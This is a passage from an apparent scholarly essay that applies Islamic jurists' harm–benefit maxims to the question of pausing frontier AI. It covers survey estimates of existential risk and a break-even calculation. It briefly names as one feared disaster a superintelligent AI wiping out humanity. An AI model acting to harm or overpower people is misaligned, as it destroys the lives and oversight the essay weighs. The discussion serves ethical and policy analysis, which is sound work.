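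Muhsin and colleagues, citing the Hanbali jurist al-Tufi (d. 1316), state a narrower rule, that averting harm comes first only when harm and benefit are equal, and otherwise the larger prevails. Jabir and 'Aql agree, and warn against reading the jurists' statements that harm comes first as a general ranking, since neither harm nor benefit is always weightier. If al-Burnu means that a benefit prevails whenever it is larger than the harm, his rule and al-Tufi's always give the same answer, and the maxim only breaks ties.

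Other jurists simply weigh benefit against harm and rule by whichever is greater. Ibn Taymiyya wrote that when an act has both a benefit and a harm, God prescribes it if the benefit prevails and forbids it if the harm prevails. He gave the example of siege engines, which Muslims may use in an obligatory war although the stones will kill women and children, whom it is forbidden to kill deliberately. Al-Shatibi, the theorist of the law's purposes, held that the Lawgiver considers only the predominant side in a ruling. In the Iraqi study *Prioritizing Conflicting and Competing Benefits and Harms* (2025), Al-oubaidi likewise tells jurists to base their rulings on whichever side is greater.

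Al-Shatibi and al-'Izz would nearly always reach the same verdict, but al-Shatibi gives an outweighed harm no standing in the ruling, while al-'Izz still counts it as a harm, and sometimes as one that someone must compensate for. A person told to put up with a harm for the common benefit would probably prefer al-'Izz's account, because it allows him to ask what he is owed.

### Al-Qaradawi's rules for public interest

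Modern jurists often decide questions that no text addresses, especially in politics and medicine, by asking what serves the public. The danger is that a jurist can defend almost anything that way. Shaham (2020), in *Legal Maxims (qawāʿid fiqhiyya) in Yūsuf al-Qaraḍāwī's Jurisprudence and Fatwas*, argues that al-Qaradawi used the maxims to limit such appeals. Al-Qaradawi ranked the revealed texts first, the purposes of the law second and the maxims third. He rejected a claimed public benefit that had no textual support if it contradicted a clear text or a well-established maxim.

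When a benefit and a harm clash, al-Qaradawi wanted the jurist to aim for the greatest benefit and the least harm, and to prefer averting harm. But he accepted a small harm that secures a great benefit and a temporary harm that guarantees a permanent benefit, and he held that nobody should give up a certain benefit for fear of an imagined harm. The priority of averting harm covers a tie, but no rule deals specifically with a harm only slightly smaller than the benefit. The most natural reading is that averting harm remains the default there, so al-Qaradawi would give it more weight than al-Tufi did.

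His fatwas show how much control the maxims gave him. He allowed the Muslim Brothers to take part in politics under governments that do not apply Islamic law, because staying out would harm them more. His conditions included that participants have real power and check from time to time whether the results still justify taking part. Yet he forbade Palestinian citizens of Israel to stand for the Knesset, the Israeli parliament. He admitted that members could use their seats to fight for their community's rights, but he thought that sitting there implied recognition of the state, and that this was the greater harm. He cited the priority of averting harm and three maxims that favour universal, general and lasting benefits over partial, particular and brief ones.

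A reader who does not share his view that recognition would be a grave harm could use the same four maxims to permit the candidacy. Al-Qaradawi acknowledged something similar when he disagreed with the Saudi mufti Bin Baz over the Oslo Accords between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization, saying that they differed over how to read the political situation and not over the law. A jurist who applies the maxims must name the harm and the benefit and say why one is larger, which gives his critics something to dispute, but the maxims don't supply the estimates.

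Averting harm can also mean using a new technique rather than holding back. Al-Qaradawi cited the maxim to support parents' duty to vaccinate their children against polio and the use of genetic mapping to prevent hereditary disease. In both cases, the harm to be averted was the illness.

### Whether an equal harm cancels a benefit

The dispute over ties that al-Zarkashi recorded concerns reasoning by analogy. When jurists extend a ruling to a new case this way, they look for the reason that makes the ruling fitting, usually a benefit it secures. Al-Zarkashi asked what happens to that reason when someone points out an equal harm.

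Suppose a city lets ambulances cross at red lights to save lives, but its engineers find that at one junction this kills as many pedestrians as it saves patients. Most theorists, among them Ibn al-Hajib (d. 1249), would say that the exemption is no longer justified there. They cited the priority of averting harm, and they also argued that fittingness depends on how people ordinarily judge things, and people don't call something a benefit when an equal harm comes with it. A merchant who gains a hundred dinars and loses a hundred on the same sale doesn't say that he made money.

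Al-Razi and al-Baydawi held that the justification remains valid. The ambulances at that junction still save patients, even though pedestrians die. Al-Zarkashi adds that some attributed this view to the apparent meaning of al-Shafi'i's words.

Both sides nevertheless refuse to act on the justification, because a jurist who relied on the benefit would be preferring one of two equal things for no reason or, if the harm were larger, knowingly accepting the greater harm. They agree that the exemption should not apply in that case and disagree only about why.

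The disagreement could matter later if the city builds a footbridge and the pedestrian deaths stop. Al-Razi can then say that the original reason was there all along and now applies again. Ibn al-Hajib would presumably have to re-establish it, though that would be easy in this case.

This seems to conflict with al-'Izz, who said that in a tie a person may sometimes simply choose. But al-'Izz was mainly telling people how to act, while al-Zarkashi was asking what can justify a rule. Jabir and 'Aql mention a man with two equally good animals for sacrifice, who may pick either. A jurist cannot make law this way, because he owes other people a reason. When a tie leaves him without one, he can conclude only that the proposed reason doesn't support a new ruling, not that the act is forbidden. In the junction example, the ordinary rule about red lights applies again.

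### Whether exact ties occur

Ibn al-Qayyim, Ibn Taymiyya's student, denied that any act has equal harm and benefit. In *Miftah Dar al-Sa'ada* he allowed that such an act is logically possible but said no evidence shows that one exists. He argued that if doing an act is better for the person, its benefit outweighs its harm, and if leaving it is better, its harm outweighs its benefit. When harm and benefit meet in a single act, he held, one must overcome the other.

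That last step looks weak, since two equal weights on a scale do balance. In practice it hardly matters whether he was right, because a jurist can be unable to tell which side is larger even when one of them is. Jabir and 'Aql likewise say that two harms are never equal in reality and only seem so to someone who has not managed to measure them. They think a jurist who finds an apparent tie should look again for something that breaks it. Al-'Izz had said that a man with a diseased hand who fears keeping it and losing it equally may do either. Jabir and 'Aql want him to go by whichever danger seems more probable. They also describe passengers on a burning ship far from shore, who will die whether they stay aboard or jump. The passengers may do either, but Jabir and 'Aql would have them jump, since someone might pick them up and drowning hurts less than burning.

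They also cite a shipwreck case that fits less well. A ship is sinking in a storm, and everyone will drown unless the crew lightens it by throwing some of the passengers overboard. Al-'Izz and Ibn al-Qayyim both ruled that the crew may not do this, even by drawing lots, because all the passengers have an equal right to life. Jabir and 'Aql treat this as a tie, although far fewer people would die if the crew threw some overboard. Al-'Izz did not accept that the number saved could justify killing innocent people, so his four steps do not cover everything he believed about harm. The prohibition was not absolute, though, because he allowed Muslims at war to kill women and children whom the enemy used as shields.

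Al-Tufi's version of the maxim applies only when harm and benefit are equal. If exact ties are rare or impossible, it would almost never apply unless "equal" means "too close for a competent jurist to tell which is greater". This is also the most sensible meaning of "comparable".

### Factory and farms

Jabir and 'Aql mention a district where factory waste is bound to harm farming. They side with the farmers, because food is a necessity and the manufactured goods are not. To compare the versions of the maxim, suppose that the goods are just as necessary, that nobody can clean the waste or move the factory, and that the jurist need only count livelihoods. The factory would support 100 households. The table shows the ruling under each version if the waste would ruin 110, 100, 90 or 10 farming households.

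| Version of the maxim | 110 farms lost | 100 | 90 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm always comes first (the bare wording) | refuse | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| Harm usually comes first, unless the benefit outweighs it (al-Suyuti, Ibn Nujaym, al-Burnu) | refuse | refuse | permit, if a small margin is enough | permit |
| Harm comes first only when the two are equal (al-Tufi) | refuse | refuse | permit | permit |
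| The larger side prevails, and a tie stays open (al-'Izz) | refuse | choose or wait | permit | permit |
| Only the larger side counts (al-Shatibi) | refuse | no answer | permit | permit |
| A small harm is excusable for a great benefit, and otherwise averting harm is preferable (al-Qaradawi) | refuse | refuse | probably refuse | permit |

Every version of the maxim forbids the factory when it would ruin 110 farms, and a jurist reasoning without the maxim would forbid it too. When it would ruin only ten, every version except the bare wording permits it. The other five versions differ only in the two middle columns, where the number of farms lost equals the number of households supported or falls slightly short of it.

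This condition limits what the maxim can add to the case for pausing frontier AI. If the expected harm of going on is greater than the benefits that a pause would forgo, ordinary weighing already favours the pause. If the harm is far smaller, almost none of these jurists' rules would let the maxim justify a pause. Unless a jurist takes the bare wording literally, the maxim makes a difference only when harm and benefit are close, and people who cannot measure a catastrophe or a cure precisely may often find them close. Even in the factory district, where the jurist only has to count households, a survey could easily be wrong by ten. Al-Tufi's follower could not then tell 90 farms from 100, and would refuse the factory in both cases.

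None of these jurists gives a number for the margin. Two competent muftis could weigh ninety ruined farms against a hundred new livelihoods and reach different rulings, as jurists did on truces longer than four months but shorter than a year.

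## How jurists measure the size of a harm or a benefit

A jurist who lets a large benefit outweigh a harm has to explain what makes one larger than the other. In the factory district he could count households, because both the factory and the waste affected livelihoods. Few conflicts allow both sides to be counted in the same unit. A new road may save thousands of people an hour a day and also kill a few of them each year, and there is no common unit for comparing the hours with the deaths.

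*General Principles for Weighing Competing Benefits* (2007), by Abdullah al-Fawwaz and Muhammad Sama'i of Mu'tah University in Jordan, groups jurists' tests under three criteria: how strong a benefit's effect is, how general it is and how likely it is to occur. It covers conflicts between benefits, but others use much the same tests when harms are involved. One example is Ahmad's *Metode Pentarjihan Maslahah Dan Mafsadah Dalam Hukum Islam Semasa* (2008), a Malaysian study of how to choose between benefits and harms.

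### Necessities, needs and improvements

The strength of a benefit depends mainly on its rank. Islamic legal theory ranks people's interests by what happens when they go unmet. Without the necessities (*daruriyyat*), life in this world falls into disorder and people lose their happiness in the next. Without the needs (*hajiyyat*), people can carry on, but with hardship. Al-Fawwaz and Sama'i give buying and selling, hiring, and divorce as examples of needs. The improvements (*tahsiniyyat*), such as good manners and clean habits, make life decent and refined, but losing them causes no hardship. Necessities take priority over needs, and needs over improvements.

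Ahmad uses the ranks to compare harms directly with benefits. In 2002 the Malaysian government ordered garages to display their prices for spare parts and labour. He classes traders' customary freedom not to display prices as an improvement and customers' protection from frequent cheating as a need, so averting the harm came first. He puts the benefit first in a country where no candidate for ruler is also a religious scholar. He argues that people there should choose the competent administrator, because orderly government is a necessity, while the administrator's lack of religious learning damages only a need. Ahmad did not need the maxim in either case, because the interests at stake differed in rank and he gave priority to the higher one.

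In his second example, the choice can also depend on how a jurist classifies religious learning. One who thought that nobody could govern rightly without it would call it a necessity and might reject the administrator.

Al-Shatibi held that the ranks are also connected, so that the complete loss of improvements ends up damaging needs, and the complete loss of needs ends up damaging necessities. Trade, for example, is only a need. People walk further when one market closes, but they may starve if every market does.

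### Religion, life, intellect, lineage and property

The necessities protect five interests: religion, life, intellect, lineage and property. Al-Ghazali (d. 1111) thought that any law meant to reform people must protect these interests. He pointed out that all the revealed laws forbid unbelief, killing, adultery, theft and drunkenness.

According to al-Fawwaz and Sama'i, scholars come close to consensus on ranking the five in that order. Someone who is choking and has only wine at hand may drink it, because life comes before intellect. A woman may have her womb removed if her life depends on it, because life comes before lineage. A bystander who sees one man assaulting a woman and another robbing a man, but can stop only one of them, should protect the woman.

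Not everyone uses this order. Muhsin, Amanullah and Zakariyah, in *Sub-Maxims Related to the Minimization of Harms in Unavoidable Circumstances*, put progeny before intellect. They also say that sailors may throw cargo overboard to save the people on a ship. They class protecting that cargo as a need, although property is one of the five necessities. This makes sense if an interest and its rank are separate. A family's last sack of flour and a merchant's tenth shipment of silk are both property, but only losing the flour threatens to ruin anyone. A jurist therefore has to ask which interest an act affects and how badly.

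### Breadth, duration and likelihood

Al-Fawwaz and Sama'i measure how general a benefit is by how many people gain from it and how long it lasts. One of their examples of breadth is a merchant who hoards food during a shortage. If he refuses to sell, the authorities may sell his stock for him at its proper price, because the public's interest in having food comes before his interest in a higher profit.

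The merchant still gets his money. Muhsin and colleagues say that a person who bears a permanent harm for the public's sake should receive compensation. They cite al-Shatibi's ruling that if the authorities take someone's land for a mosque, the owner must get other land or a suitable sum.

For duration, jurists cite the Prophet's saying that God most loves the deeds that are kept up, even if small. Ahmad applies this to a rich man who goes on a voluntary pilgrimage every year while religious schools are short of money. Ahmad says he should endow the schools instead, because a pilgrimage ends when he comes home, while an educated student goes on helping others. Al-Qaradawi's own list of measures, which Hasan Khattab follows in *Rules for Practising the Jurisprudence of Balancing*, is very similar: size, breadth, depth, effect and permanence.

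Jurists also compare benefits by likelihood, putting a certain or probable benefit before a conjectural one. Al-Fawwaz and Sama'i give the example of a woman whose husband has been missing so long that he is probably dead. A judge may end the marriage and let her remarry, because her benefit from a new marriage is real and his interest in the old one is now conjectural.

Jurists also consider whether a benefit can be replaced, and they put an irreplaceable benefit before a replaceable one. A man at prayer who sees someone about to die must stop and help, even if he then misses the proper time for the prayer, because he can make up the prayer later.

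### When the measures disagree

These tests are most useful when they all favour the same side, but Ahmad describes a case in which they conflict. A Muslim army is too small to win, and most of its soldiers will probably die if they fight. The war is in defence of religion, the first of the five interests, so by the ranking alone they should fight on. Ahmad says that they may surrender, so likelihood outweighs the ranking in this case. The benefit to religion is merely conjectural, since they are going to lose, while the danger to their lives is highly probable.

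Al-Fawwaz and Sama'i hold that when an end conflicts with a means, the end takes priority if both have the same rank, and otherwise the higher-ranked one does. For example, Muslims may not give money to an enemy at war with them, because it would strengthen him, but they may pay him a ransom for a prisoner, because the prisoner's life matters more.

These jurists give no comparable rule for a conflict between a necessity for a few people and a need for very many. If a necessity always took priority, a city could not build a bridge to shorten a million journeys when one worker would probably die building it, yet cities do build such bridges. But if numbers could always outweigh rank, enough saved minutes would justify any number of deaths. Some combination of rank and numbers seems unavoidable, and none of these jurists says what it should be.

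In one extreme case, the benefit must meet a high standard under every criterion at once. An enemy advances behind Muslim captives, and the defenders can stop him only by shooting through them. Al-Razi, as Khattab quotes him, set out the argument for shooting. The benefit must be necessary, certain and universal, meaning that the enemy would otherwise conquer and kill the whole community. If the defenders only fear defeat, they may not shoot. This is a sensible standard for knowingly killing innocent people, but if jurists applied it everywhere, they would forbid the bridge.

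The nearest thing to a common scale is the set of categories Islamic law applies to acts. Ahmad treats an obligatory act as carrying the greatest benefit and a recommended one the least, while a forbidden act carries the greatest harm and a discouraged one the least. A jurist can then compare benefits and harms by grade, so that an obligation prevails over something merely discouraged. But the grades do not always match the size of the benefit or harm. Al-Fawwaz and Sama'i note that a creditor must give more time to a debtor who cannot pay, yet jurists consider it better to cancel the debt, which is only recommended. The scale is also of little help with a new technology, because the jurist is still trying to find out whether the technology is obligatory, permitted or forbidden.

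Vaezi, the Shi'i author who split the maxim into four claims, proposes weighing a harm against a benefit by four factors: the category of each act, the kind of duty involved, the probability of each outcome, and its importance to the Lawgiver. If the first two do not settle the matter, he lets a very high probability outweigh a very low importance, and a very high importance outweigh a very low probability. He says little about the cases in between and leaves a full method to later research.

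None of these authors offers a common unit for measuring harms and benefits. Al-Fawwaz and Sama'i conclude that weighing benefits is mostly up to the jurist's own judgement, and that he must understand the actual situation as well as the law. Their tests can still show that a ruling is badly reasoned, for instance because it put a luxury before a life or counted only the people who gain.

### Whether a forgone benefit is itself a harm

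A jurist must also decide what counts as a harm and what counts as a benefit. If a pause on frontier AI delayed a cure, patients who might have lived would die. A jurist could classify those deaths as a lost benefit or as a harm, and the choice matters because the maxim gives priority to averting harm.

Shi'i legal theorists have argued over this for more than two centuries, usually with the example of a man who prays in a building he has no right to enter. Vaezi reports that al-Qummi, writing in the late eighteenth century, accepted the maxim in part. In his view, the man should give up the prayer to avoid trespassing if it is only recommended, and should pray somewhere else if it is obligatory and he can do so.

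Al-Qummi objected that if the prayer is obligatory and the man can perform it nowhere else, leaving it out is also forbidden and harmful. The man then faces a harm whether he prays or not, so the maxim does not apply. He has to work out which harm is lesser and accept it.

Al-Ansari (d. 1864) gave two reasons for thinking that neglecting a duty is harmful. First, if people lost only a reward by neglecting their duties, the duties could not bind them, since anyone could say he was content to do without the rewards of paradise. Second, the smallest forbidden act would then be worse than neglecting the greatest duty, because only the forbidden act would bring punishment, yet everyone counts abandoning prayer among the gravest sins.

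Al-Khurasani replied that an obligation involves a binding benefit in doing the act and no separate binding harm in omitting it. Otherwise every duty would be two duties, and anyone who neglected a duty would deserve two punishments, one for losing the benefit and one for incurring the harm, which nobody believes. The man in the building therefore still faces a benefit on one side and a harm on the other, and al-Qummi has given no reason to set the maxim aside.

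This is a good argument about how many sins a person commits, but it doesn't show how much damage he does. Nasir Makarem Shirazi, a contemporary ayatollah who sides with al-Qummi, gives the example of zakat, the alms that Muslims with enough wealth must pay. A rich man who withholds zakat may commit only one sin, but poor people go hungry as a result, and their poverty causes further harm to them and to society.

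Vaezi defends al-Khurasani more carefully. He admits that neglecting a duty can cause harm, but says that a command's direct meaning is to secure a benefit, and that a jurist facing a conflict should go by the direct meaning. He also replies to al-Ansari that God may punish a person for disobeying a binding order whether or not the disobedience did any harm. This reply works, but the point about direct meaning is weaker because it makes the result depend on wording. "Feed the hungry" and "do not let the hungry starve" require the same thing, and hungry people should not have a weaker claim because the lawgiver chose the first version.

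Several Sunni jurists hold views closer to al-Qummi's. Al-Ghazali defined harm as whatever causes the loss of one of the five interests, and said that averting such a loss is a benefit. Al-'Izz counted the neglect of an obligatory benefit as a harm. Al-Razi, whom Ahmad cites, wrote that giving up much good because of a little evil is a great evil.

But not every missed benefit can be a harm, or a shopkeeper who closed early would be harming everyone who might have come in. Al-Qummi avoided this by speaking only of obligations that a person cannot fulfil in any other way. Al-Ghazali's definition is also limited, because it covers only the loss of something the law protects. Someone who dies of a disease that a drug would have cured loses his life, whereas someone whose salary stays the same loses nothing he had. On either account, a forgone cure is much more plausibly a harm than a forgone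 profit.

It is harder to say whether anyone owes the patient a drug that does not exist yet. If there is such a duty, it is probably a communal one, which the whole community owes until enough people have carried it out. Vaezi says that a prohibition always prevails over a communal duty, presumably because somebody else can perform the duty. If other researchers could find the drug with existing tools, al-Qummi's objection would not help a developer who wants to train a stronger model. The objection would apply again if finding the drug required a stronger model, because nobody else could then perform the duty.

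### From the maxim to the lesser evil

If a forgone cure does count as a harm to life, the jurist is comparing two harms. Jabir and 'Aql treat this as a separate form of conflict, with its own rule that one commits the lesser harm to prevent the greater. Muhsin and colleagues illustrate the rule with the story of a Bedouin who began to urinate in the Prophet's mosque. The companions shouted at him, but the Prophet told them to let him finish and then had a bucket of water poured over the place. Stopping him would have hurt him and might have spread the urine further.

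The change of rule matters most in a tie. Most jurists who accept the maxim would tell a person to refrain when harm and benefit are equal. Muhsin and colleagues say that a person who must choose between two equal harms may choose either. So if a jurist is persuaded to count the lost cures as a harm, the maxim no longer favours holding back in a tie. When the two sides are clearly unequal, the change makes little difference, because almost every version of the maxim already favours the larger side.

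Another maxim limits the freedom to choose by forbidding anyone to remove a harm by means of an equal harm. Ahmad applies it to a man who will be killed unless he kills an innocent person. One person dies either way, but the man must accept his own death because jurists regard becoming a killer as worse than being a victim.

A supporter of a pause could argue from this case that the deaths on the two sides are not alike, because a developer whose model caused a catastrophe would have brought about the deaths, while people who pause would only have failed to prevent deaths from disease. The comparison is imperfect, since the developer does not intend to kill anyone. The argument is weaker if a pause keeps a finished drug from patients, because whoever ordered the pause would then be doing more than failing to prevent deaths, and stronger if nobody has discovered the drug yet.

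The rule that a few people may bear a harm for the sake of the public also does not fit the case well. Jurists require compensation when the harm is permanent, and nobody can compensate a patient who dies waiting.

### A drug, a growing economy and a convenience

These definitions are clear enough to apply to AI, though none of the jurists was ranking its benefits. People who say that AI will do great good usually mean several benefits at once, and these carry different weights under the jurists' tests.

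Suppose that a stronger model would help chemists find a drug for a fatal disease. The drug protects life, the second of the five interests, at the rank of necessity. It would save people for as long as anyone knew how to make it, and the loss to patients who died before it arrived could not be made up. The breadth of the benefit depends on how many people have the disease. The case for the benefit is weakest on likelihood. Khattab insists that a benefit must be real, which a jurist must establish by investigation rather than assume. A company's hope of finding a cure would not pass that test by itself, but evidence that earlier models had helped to find working drugs would strengthen the case.

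Economic growth has no fixed rank, because its value depends on who receives it and what they lack. In a poor country it is at least a need, since it makes earning a living easier, and it becomes a necessity where it pays for food, clean water or clinics. In a rich country it is a need for struggling households and mostly an improvement for the rest.

Ahmad reasons in much the same way that a government that cannot pay for both luxury building projects and help for the poor should help the poor first. He argues that a country that neglects its poor will sooner or later become weak and disorderly, while no country collapses because it lacks a luxury project. He adds, following al-'Izz, that the interests of the poor come before those of the rich, who do not suffer in the same way when they miss a chance to become richer.

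This argument, though, applies to growth only where it brings relief. If the profits from AI in a poor country went mainly to a few investors, most of its people would still lack what they lacked before, and a jurist could not rank the growth as a necessity. Growth in a rich country is not always trivial either. By al-Shatibi's reasoning, if the economy stagnated until it could no longer maintain its hospitals, the loss would reach the necessities there too.

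Convenience has the lowest rank. A program that plans a holiday or drafts a routine letter saves people trouble, and losing it would annoy them but cause no real hardship. The same program may meet a need for a blind person who uses it to read his post. For most users it is an improvement, even if there are a billion of them.

| Benefit of AI | Rank | Interest protected | Breadth and duration |
|---|---|---|---|
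| Drug for a fatal disease | necessity | life | patients with the disease, now and later |
| Growth in a poor country | need, or necessity where people lack food, clean water or medical care | property, and often life | potentially most of the population, if the gains reach them |
| Growth in a rich country | need for poorer households, improvement for most others | property | many people, but each gains less that he urgently lacks |
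| Convenience | improvement | none of the five directly | very many people, usually for a short time |

A developer who defends a stronger model as convenient is therefore weighing the lowest rank of benefit against a danger to life, and only the breadth of that benefit could make up the difference. If he can point to cures, rank doesn't settle the comparison, because deaths from a catastrophe and deaths from a disease both concern life at the rank of necessity. A jurist would then have to compare how many people might die on each side and how likely those deaths are.

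## Weighing an uncertain catastrophe against cures and growth

No harm ranks higher than the destruction of a whole community, which would take away life, religion and everything else the law protects at once. Yet jurists generally act only on harms they think probable, and disregard those they think rare or imagined. These two principles seldom conflict, but they do over AI. If a stronger model had a one in a hundred chance of killing everyone, a jurist could treat that as the gravest of harms or dismiss it as too unlikely to consider, with good authority for either position.

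At the start of his *Qawa'id*, al-'Izz defended disregarding rare harms. A traveller sets out because he expects to arrive safely, and a merchant buys stock because he expects to sell it. Some of them turn out to be wrong, but al-'Izz said that only ignorant people would let these occasional failures stop them from pursuing benefits that usually follow.

His reasoning works because the failures are few and separate. When bandits rob one caravan, other merchants go on trading, and over the years their gains exceed the loss. If a catastrophe killed everyone, nobody would be left to make up the loss. The maxim ranks harm above benefit but sets no threshold for how likely either must be, so it doesn't help here. A jurist also can't judge whether the harm and benefit are comparable until he has decided how much weight to give an unlikely harm.

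### Captives used as a shield

The argument for shooting through Muslim captives, which Khattab quotes from al-Razi, goes back to al-Ghazali's *al-Mustasfa*. Mtupah (1990) explains in *The Theory of al-Masalih al-Mursalah in Islamic Law* that al-Razi based his main work on legal theory partly on that book. In al-Ghazali's case, if the defenders hold their fire, the enemy will overrun the country and kill all the Muslims, including the captives. If they shoot, they will kill innocent people, which no text or precedent permits.

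Al-Ghazali would let them shoot. He argued that the captives will die either way, and that the law's clear purpose is to minimize killing where it cannot prevent it. But no specific text supports this interest, and Mtupah reports that al-Ghazali accepted such an interest only if it was necessary, certain and universal. Needs and improvements, the two lower ranks of interest, could not justify a ruling without support from a text.

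He explained the conditions through cases that fail them. If an enemy inside a fortress shields himself with a Muslim, the attackers may not shoot, because they can do without the fortress and are not sure of taking it. Passengers on a sinking ship may not throw one person overboard to save the rest, because the people who would drown are not the whole community. Starving travellers may not draw lots and eat the loser, for the same reason.

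An AI catastrophe that killed everyone would clearly be universal, and averting it would be necessary, but the condition of certainty is harder to meet. Al-Ghazali relaxed this condition slightly, saying that a belief close to certainty is enough when the danger is universal and very grave. That might cover a general who has watched the enemy army arrive, but it doesn't cover a danger that most of those who fear it put at one in ten or one in a hundred.

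Ibn al-Munayyir (d. 1284), a Maliki jurist from Alexandria, thought the condition impossible to meet. He said that nobody can be certain about future events, and that the Prophet had promised that no enemy would ever wipe out the Muslim community. Al-Zarkashi replied that jurists often discuss rare or even impossible cases to train the mind. He added that al-Ghazali meant the people of one threatened district, whereas the promise covers the whole community. A Muslim who accepts this reply may still think that revelation rules out human extinction through AI. But the promise would not rule out a disaster that killed a large part of humanity, which would raise the same question.

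Al-Ghazali's conditions determine when people may kill the innocent to avert a catastrophe, and killing the innocent is much worse than a pause. In *The Revival of the Religious Sciences* he asked for far less certainty when the precaution required little sacrifice. Suppose a stranger tells you that a snake has poisoned your dinner. You leave the food, however good it looks, because you lose only a meal if he is lying and save your life if he is telling the truth. Al-Ghazali used the story to argue against people who would not give up present pleasures because they doubted the next life.

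The same jurist requires near-certainty before the defenders shoot but accepts a stranger's word as reason enough to skip a meal, because skipping a meal does much less harm. A pause that only reduced growth would be closer to skipping the meal, though the loss would be much larger. If the pause also delayed cures, people would die as a result, and the jurist would have to ask for better evidence. He still would not need the near-certainty required for shooting, because the patients would be killed by disease, not by the people who paused.

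In *The Rules of Killing at War*, Abou El Fadl (1999) finds a tension throughout the classical law of war between judging by ultimate benefits and upholding certain principles whatever the benefit or harm. Al-Ghazali uses both approaches, counting lives when the whole community is in danger but refusing to count them in the ship example.

### Threshold, severity or multiplication

Jurists most often dealt with uncertain harm by setting a threshold of likelihood. Al-Shatibi sorted lawful acts by how often they lead to harm. Digging a well just outside a house door is forbidden because someone coming out in the dark is practically certain to fall in. Digging one where people hardly ever pass is allowed, and so is eating food that rarely makes anyone ill. Selling weapons to an enemy at war, or grapes to a winemaker, usually leads to harm, and al-Shatibi treated such acts much like those certain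 to cause it. Jurists disagreed about acts that lead to harm often but not usually, such as some credit sales that people use to disguise interest, which Malik forbade and al-Shafi'i allowed.

Al-Shatibi argued that rare harms can be ignored because no benefit in ordinary life is entirely free of harm. Judges, for example, convict on the word of witnesses although witnesses sometimes lie. The Mejelle's refusal to give weight to mere supposition and al-Qaradawi's rule against giving up a certain benefit for an imagined harm rest on the same idea, since without some threshold people could forbid anything by imagining a harm it might cause.

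But a threshold based only on likelihood treats a one per cent chance of a stomach ache the same as a one per cent chance of extinction. The rare harms in al-Shatibi's examples fall on one person or a few, so they don't show whether he would have ignored an equally rare danger to everybody.

A jurist can instead put severity first, so that a grave enough harm counts however unlikely it is. The poisoned dinner supports this, at least where the precaution is easy. So does Vaezi's proposal that very high importance should outweigh very low probability. But people can imagine a total disaster on either side. One person may fear that AI will destroy humanity, while another fears that stopping AI will leave humanity helpless against an engineered plague, or that governments will build a permanent tyranny to enforce the ban. Severity alone can't decide between these fears, so the jurist still has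 to ask which disaster is more likely.

The last option is to multiply the chance of a harm by its size. A one per cent chance of killing 8 billion people then counts the same as the certain death of 80 million. No classical jurist cited so far did this, and mathematicians worked out the theory of probability only in the seventeenth century. But Islamic legal writing does contain the elements of this calculation. Al-Fawwaz and Sama'i weigh a benefit by its strength, breadth and likelihood, the quantities one would multiply, but apply them as separate tests. Al-'Izz told jurists to estimate both the benefit and the harm and follow the larger.

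The doctrine of blocking the means comes closer still, because jurists who apply it compare a future harm with a future benefit. In the Saudi legal journal *al-Qada'iyya*, Ali al-Umayrini (2015) reports that jurists forbid a lawful act when it leads to a harm equal to its hoped-for benefit. He also cites al-Shatibi for the view that a jurist must consider the consequences of acts.

Multiplication has the advantage that a small change in the evidence changes the ruling only slightly. A follower of al-'Izz or al-Ghazali would object that it justifies throwing a passenger overboard. A jurist who used it would have to limit it to choices that don't involve deliberately killing anyone.

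### How likely experts think a catastrophe is

Each treatment needs an estimate of the risk, and the estimates vary widely. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, relies on a survey that Grace and colleagues published in 2024. They asked more than 2,500 researchers who had published in leading AI venues how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe. The median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question, and the mean was above 10%, probably because a minority gave much higher estimates than the rest. All of them answered before the models of 2025 and 2026 existed.

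Jones, an economist at Stanford, uses a lower baseline of a 1% chance of extinction over roughly the next decade if nobody spends anything on prevention. He also tries values from 0 to 2%, a range he calls conservative.

At the other extreme, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that catastrophe is almost certain. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argues against them, gives no estimate of his own. One model in his *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) gives equal weight to seven probabilities of catastrophe from 1% to 99%, which average 50%. This represents ignorance and is not a forecast.

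These people do not all have the same disaster in mind. Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, describes the two that worry Jones. In one, somebody uses AI to make a virus that kills everyone, and in the other, an AI much more intelligent than people wipes them out, perhaps without malice. A jurist might well judge one of these disasters probable and the other imaginary.

Under al-Shatibi's scheme, a 5 or 10% chance of catastrophe is hard to call rare, but it is far from usual, so it probably belongs in the same category as the credit sales that jurists disputed. Only an estimate as high as that of Yudkowsky and Soares would meet al-Ghazali's conditions for the shield.

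It is also unclear how much weight a jurist should give these figures. Jurists take a trustworthy doctor's word on whether fasting would endanger a patient because he has seen many patients fast. AI researchers know how the models work, but none of them has seen a superintelligence. Their estimates are more reliable than a stranger's warning about a dinner, but much less reliable than a doctor's diagnosis.

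### A break-even calculation

Suppose, for illustration, that delaying stronger AI by a year would forgo cures that could have saved 6 million lives, and that a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people now alive. If we multiply the lives at stake by their probability, the delay breaks even when it lowers the chance of catastrophe by 6 million divided by 8 billion, which is 0.075 percentage points, or about one chance in 1,300.

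If a year of safety work would reduce the risk from 1% to 0.9%, the delay would save 8 million lives on average and lose 6 million, so it would be worth it. If the work would only reduce the risk to 0.95%, the delay would save 4 million and would not be worth it.

The case for a pause depends on how much the delay changes the risk. A 10% risk that a pause would not lower is no reason to pause, though it might be a reason never to build the AI. The lower the starting risk, the larger the share of it a pause must remove. To be justified, a one-year pause must remove 1.5% of a 5% risk, 7.5% of a 1% risk, or 75% of a 0.1% risk.

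The 6 million is an assumption. Bostrom puts deaths from all causes at 170,000 a day, or about 62 million a year, so the example assumes that a stronger model would prevent roughly one death in ten as soon as it arrived. That is optimistic, because new drugs take years to test and distribute. The table shows how the answer changes with the assumptions.

| Assumption | Lives forgone by a year's delay | Lives lost in a catastrophe | Fall in risk needed to break even |
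|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 6 million | 8 billion | 0.075 points |
| The cures have only a one in two chance of arriving | 3 million on average | 8 billion | 0.0375 points |
| AI would have prevented every death that year | 62 million | 8 billion | about 0.8 points |
| 80 billion future people also count | 6 million | 88 billion | about 0.007 points |
| The catastrophe falls below a likelihood threshold | 6 million | none counted | no fall is enough |

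Uncertainty about the cures favours delay. A jurist who discounts the catastrophe because it is unlikely must also discount the cures, since undiscovered drugs are just as conjectural. Writers at the Yaqeen Institute, an American Muslim research organisation, go further and put preventing definite harms before pursuing speculative benefits.

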